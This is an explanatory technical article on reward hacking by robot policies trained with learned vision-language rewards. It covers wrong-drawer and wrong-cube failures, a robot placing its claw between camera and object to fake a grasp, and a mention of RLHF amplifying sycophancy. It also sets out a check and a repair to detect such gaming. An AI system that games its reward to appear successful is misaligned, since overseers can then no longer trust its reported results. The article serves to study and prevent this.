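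Requiring three positive frames in a row, or 0.3 seconds, does not stop a robot from fooling the classifier by holding its gripper in front of the camera, because the robot can hold it there that long. Even if a position fools the classifier in only half of the frames, at random, the robot gets three positives in a row after 14 frames on average. Like any hold time, the rule helps only against brief errors, such as those caused by motion blur.

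A second check can catch a lasting error only if it differs from the first. The robot could open its gripper and back away before the classifier runs again, or a second camera could view the scene from another side. A policy would then have to reach a state that looks like success in both checks. In a grasping task, the robot can't let go and back away, but trying to lift the object and viewing it from another angle would show if the gripper had only closed in front of it.

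## Testing a stage signal before and after training

Before training with a learned reward, people usually check that it separates successful attempts from failed ones. They then check that the trained policy succeeds more often. In the CriticHack study, Luo and colleagues found that a reward can pass both checks and still teach a robot to act on the wrong object.

The rewards in that study score a whole task rather than a single stage, but Liang and colleagues used one of them to decide when a real robot should move to its next stage.

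### Robometer and RoboReward-8B

Both reward models started as vision-language models, which are pretrained on images and text. Their developers then trained them to score robot videos against an instruction. The models are meant to work on any manipulation task without a new classifier for each one.

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on over a million recordings covering 21 types of robot. For each frame, it estimates progress and the probability of success. They also trained it to pick the better of two videos, which let it learn from failed attempts that had no progress labels. Some training examples pair an instruction with a video of a different task, with the correct progress set to 0. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can't sense contact forces or grasp stability, and may miss failures that depend on them until those failures become visible.

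*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboReward-8B, which gives each episode a single score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can serve as a failed attempt to clean the pot. The researchers also cut successful videos short to create examples of partial progress.

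On 2,831 test episodes with labels checked by people, RoboReward-8B was off by 0.665 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. When it supplied the reward for training a real robot arm, success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Rewards from a person raised success to 75% and 90% on the same tasks. Lee and colleagues left tasks with several stages to future work.

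### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

In the drawer task, the instruction is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

Luo and colleagues started with a policy trained on demonstrations. In 512 attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. They then trained it with different rewards for 5,040 episodes per run. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The completion reward in the last row uses the true position of the middle drawer.

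| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, which would look satisfactory without a measure of wrong-object failures. Those failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every Robometer run in the first row and by at most 4.1 in every completion run. This difference is unlikely to be luck. Of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, only two separate the highest five from the lowest five, so chance alone would produce such a clean split 0.8% of the time.

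Liang and colleagues used the recipe in the second row on their real arm. The reward at each step is the predicted progress minus 1, and the episode ends when the success probability exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this success detector to 4,464 drawer attempts from a separate set of experiments. It fired on 89% of wrong-object failures, 73% of successes and 2% of other failures. It also fired earlier on wrong-object failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Under this recipe, a policy that triggers an early false success avoids several dozen steps of penalties.

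In Liang and colleagues' two-stage task, the same detector moves the robot to the next stage. A robot that had to open a drawer and then put something in it would therefore often start the second stage with the wrong drawer open. Luo and colleagues didn't test this kind of task.

The drawer policies were tested on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained with the Robometer reward in 24.2%, and those trained with the completion reward in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with completion. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rewards' wrong-drawer rates runs from 4 to 25 percentage points, so it is fairly certain that the Robometer policies make this error more often, but uncertain how much more.

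### How AUROC hides the problem

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC (the chance that a success outscores a failure) was .850 overall but only .539 against wrong-object failures.

The failures consist of wrong-object failures W and other failures N. If λ is the share of failures that are in W, and S stands for the successes, then

AUROC(S, all failures) = λ · AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(S, N).

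Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, so λ = 0.17. The AUROC was .539 against wrong-object failures and .914 against the others, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been .76. Computing a separate AUROC for each type of failure would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to distinguish the types.

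Changing the instruction helps explain the low figure of .539. Luo and colleagues gave Robometer videos of the initial policy and six trained policies, with four different instructions. The table shows the average success probability.

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | .68 | .62 |
| Open the top drawer | .75 | .60 |
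| Open the bottom drawer | .76 | .64 |
| Pick up the cup | .01 | .02 |

Robometer clearly detects that the robot is opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction refers to. Its training on mismatched instructions probably didn't help much, because two tasks drawn from a huge dataset usually differ in more than the position of a drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Rescoring existing videos this way needs no new robot attempts, so it is an easy first test for any reward that takes an instruction.

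These results qualify a finding by Lee and colleagues, who reported a correlation of .83 in three simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the performance of policies trained with it. They concluded that this accuracy is an effective guide to how well a reward will work. The drawer results are consistent with the correlation, since the learned rewards did raise success. But success rates and average model error don't show which failures became more common or which ones the model scores too highly.

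### Which outcomes become more frequent

The earlier false-grasp calculation multiplied each attempt's starting probability by exp(R/β) and then rescaled. The same rule explains why wrong-object failures increased even though Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score.

The rule follows from maximising the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀:

E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

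Here τ is one attempt, r(τ) is its reward, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's attempts. It is 0 if the policy hasn't changed. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total, so every attempt must have the same value of

r(τ) − β · log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)).

Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

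where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the new share of an outcome such as "wrong drawer", multiply its old share by the average of exp(r/β) over attempts with that outcome, then divide by the average over all attempts.

If the penalty is strong, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is roughly 1 + r/β. The outcome's share then changes by a factor of about

1 + (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all attempts)/β.

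An outcome therefore becomes more frequent if it scores above the average attempt, even if it scores below success. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false claims.

The drawer task shows how this works. Robometer's mean score was .64 for successes and .61 for wrong-object failures. The mean over all attempts was only .32, which implies about .18 for the other failures. With 1/β = 2, the calculation is:

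| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | exp(2 × score) | Share × exp | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | .18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 47% |

The measured shares after training were about 27%, 25% and 48%. The close match partly results from choosing a convenient β, and the calculation treats all attempts with the same outcome as equal. Luo and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using each attempt's score and choosing β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

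The formula underpredicted wrong-object failures, possibly because it can only reweight what the initial policy already does, whereas training also creates new behaviour. The training algorithm also limited the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty. The formula is therefore better at predicting the direction of a change than its size.

Successes score slightly higher, but with the class means above, strengthening the optimisation by raising 1/β to 10 still gives 37% wrong-object failures and 61% successes. The share of wrong-object failures wouldn't fall below its starting value until 1/β reached about 54.

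Strong optimisation can have worse results than mean scores suggest, because the policy moves towards whichever individual attempts score highest. In a simpler experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determined its movements. One Robometer run concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. A fall in success is easy to notice. Weaker optimisation is safer in one sense but harder to judge, because successes and wrong-object failures rise together.

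### What an outcome competes with

The comparison with the average attempt assumes that a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. This assumption was false in a second task, where the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy usually chose a cube by its position, so when it moved towards a different position, it mostly replaced correct stacks with wrong ones or the reverse. The relevant comparison was therefore between wrong and correct stacks.

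Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on Robometer's score.

| Arrangement | Mean score, wrong cube stacked | Mean score, right cube stacked | Wrong cube stacked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | .67 | .55 | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | .52 | .73 | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | .45 | .67 | 18% → 0% |

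All three predictions were correct. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, so its reward worked well when the target was there and badly when the near-red decoy was there. In the last arrangement, the policy chose a single position for both decoys, and the very low scores for stacking the blue cube outweighed the high scores for stacking the near-red one.

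The second arrangement shows why the choice of comparison matters. Wrong stacks scored .52 there, above the average of .34 for all attempts. Comparing them with all attempts would have led the researchers to predict that wrong stacks would become more common, but they disappeared. To choose the right comparison, the researchers had to know how the policy selected a cube, which they could find out by swapping the cubes and checking whether its choice followed the position or the colour. Because choosing the comparison involves judgement, it is important to make the prediction before seeing the training results.

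### A check with one batch of attempts

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so it can serve as a check on a reward before anyone trains on it:

1. Run the initial policy once from the starting conditions of the evaluation.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

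The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in the study, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In a simulator, code can label the attempts. On a real robot, a person can label videos of a few hundred attempts, but labeling every training episode would be impractical. In the 120 real-robot trials of the initial policy, Robometer's average score was .59 on wrong-object failures and .10 overall, so the check would have flagged the reward on real images too.

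The check was right in all nine studies, five where it predicted growth and four where it didn't. Seven of the predictions came before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and four of the studies reuse the same 512 drawer attempts with different rewards. Luo and colleagues also designed the check themselves. These results are good evidence that the check works in these settings, but little evidence of how often it would miss a problem on an unfamiliar task.

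The check also can't evaluate a failure that the initial policy never produces. If a trick doesn't appear in 512 attempts, its true frequency could still be as high as about 0.6%. If a trick with a frequency of 0.5% got a perfect score of 1 and all other drawer attempts kept the mean scores given above, the trick would make up 1.8% of attempts at 1/β = 2 but 39% at 1/β = 10. A long training run therefore needs further checks along the way, using attempts from the current policy.

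### Putting the other objects back

If a reward fails the check, training more gently only delays the problem. In another set of Robometer runs, which started from a different initial policy, wrong-object failures had risen after 10 of the 40 training rounds and rose again at every later measurement.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they restored the simulator's state for each of the eight video frames the model receives. They left the robot and the object named in the instruction where they were, returned every other object to its initial position, and rendered the frame again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed the drawer in its initial position, so the robot got little credit for moving it.

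This lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures on the initial policy's attempts from .61 to .19, while the mean for successes barely changed, from .64 to .61. The new overall mean was .27, so the reward passed the check. Training with it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on completion produced. The resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the real arm. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, three runs ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

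Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the images again without moving anything back still led to more wrong-object failures in both tasks, so the new rendering alone wasn't responsible. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer that far, and training with the rule reduced successes to 25.

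The repair needs no success labels, but it needs privileged state because the simulator must supply and change every object's position. It also needs a list of the objects each instruction names. A designer who has the object positions could often write a completion check instead, and on the drawer task that worked equally well. Re-rendering is most useful when there are too many tasks to write a check for each one. A policy trained this way can run on a real robot, as the hardware trials showed, but a robot that learns on hardware can't use the repair. Retraining a classifier on labelled failures is more practical in that case.

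Re-rendering also wouldn't fix most of the false positives in earlier stages. If the gripper pins a ball to the table or closes in front of it, the new image would still look like a grasp, because re-rendering doesn't move the object named in the instruction. The method could also hide damage. If the robot opened the right drawer but knocked over a cup, the new images would show the cup standing.

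### A procedure for stage signals

The study supports running the initial policy, labelling its attempts independently and comparing scores by outcome. The same approach can be extended to a grasp check, a stage estimator or a success classifier. Applying it to each stage is an inference from the whole-task results, as are the stage-specific details below.

The failures used to test a stage signal should come from the policy that is about to be trained, since demonstrations contain few failures and another policy may fail in different ways. A weak policy may never reach the later stages. If it doesn't, some attempts should start with the earlier stages already complete, for example with the object in the gripper.

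*Labels should come from information that the signal doesn't use.* For the grasp stage, useful labels might be "held", "pinned to the table", "wrong object held", "gripper in front of the object" and "no contact". If the signal uses contacts, a drop test can provide independent evidence. If it uses a camera, the labeller needs another view, because a person watching the same video as the reward model can make the same mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged grasps from a single camera, and the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

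The test should score each type of failure separately. For a detector that triggers the next stage, the test should compare how often the detector fires on each type. For a reward given at every step, it should compare the total reward over the episode, because the reweighting rule applies to whole attempts.

Suppose that episodes last 100 steps and that the reward at each step is the stage number, with no discounting. A successful attempt spends 20 steps at stage 1 and 50 at stage 3, so it earns 170. An attempt that pins the ball for 60 steps earns 60, and all other attempts earn 0. For the table, also suppose that a pin can replace any other attempt.

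| Initial policy | Successes | Pins | Other attempts | Mean total reward | Predicted change in pins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 5% | 90% | 11.5 | More frequent |
| Strong | 50% | 5% | 45% | 88 | Less frequent |

With the weak policy, the pins become more frequent even though each receives only about a third of the reward for a success. Stage rewards are especially prone to this because they reward partial progress. The same faulty grasp check can therefore be harmful for one policy and fairly harmless for another, so a signal that passed the test with one policy needs to be tested again with a different one.

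Training several policies shows how much of a result is luck, and keeping intermediate versions shows when a failure started to grow. If a trusted reward is available in simulation, it helps to train some policies on it for comparison. Without the completion runs, Luo and colleagues couldn't have told whether the wrong-object failures came from Robometer or from training in general.

*The trained policies should be rechecked with a judge that the reward doesn't use.* The recheck should count each type of failure, as well as unwanted events within successful attempts. After Robometer training, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 percentage points, while the share of wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. The first increase was larger because some successful attempts opened both drawers. If labels from the first check were used to retrain a classifier,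 the recheck needs new labels.

The recheck also needs enough trials. In an earlier hardware test with 40 trials per policy, Luo and colleagues measured wrong-object failures in 37.5% of trials after Robometer training and 17.5% after completion training. But each reward had only one training run, and neither rate differed clearly from the initial policy's 22.5%. The later test, with 120 trials and three training runs per reward, was large enough to detect a 14-point difference. Detecting rarer failures or smaller increases would require more trials.
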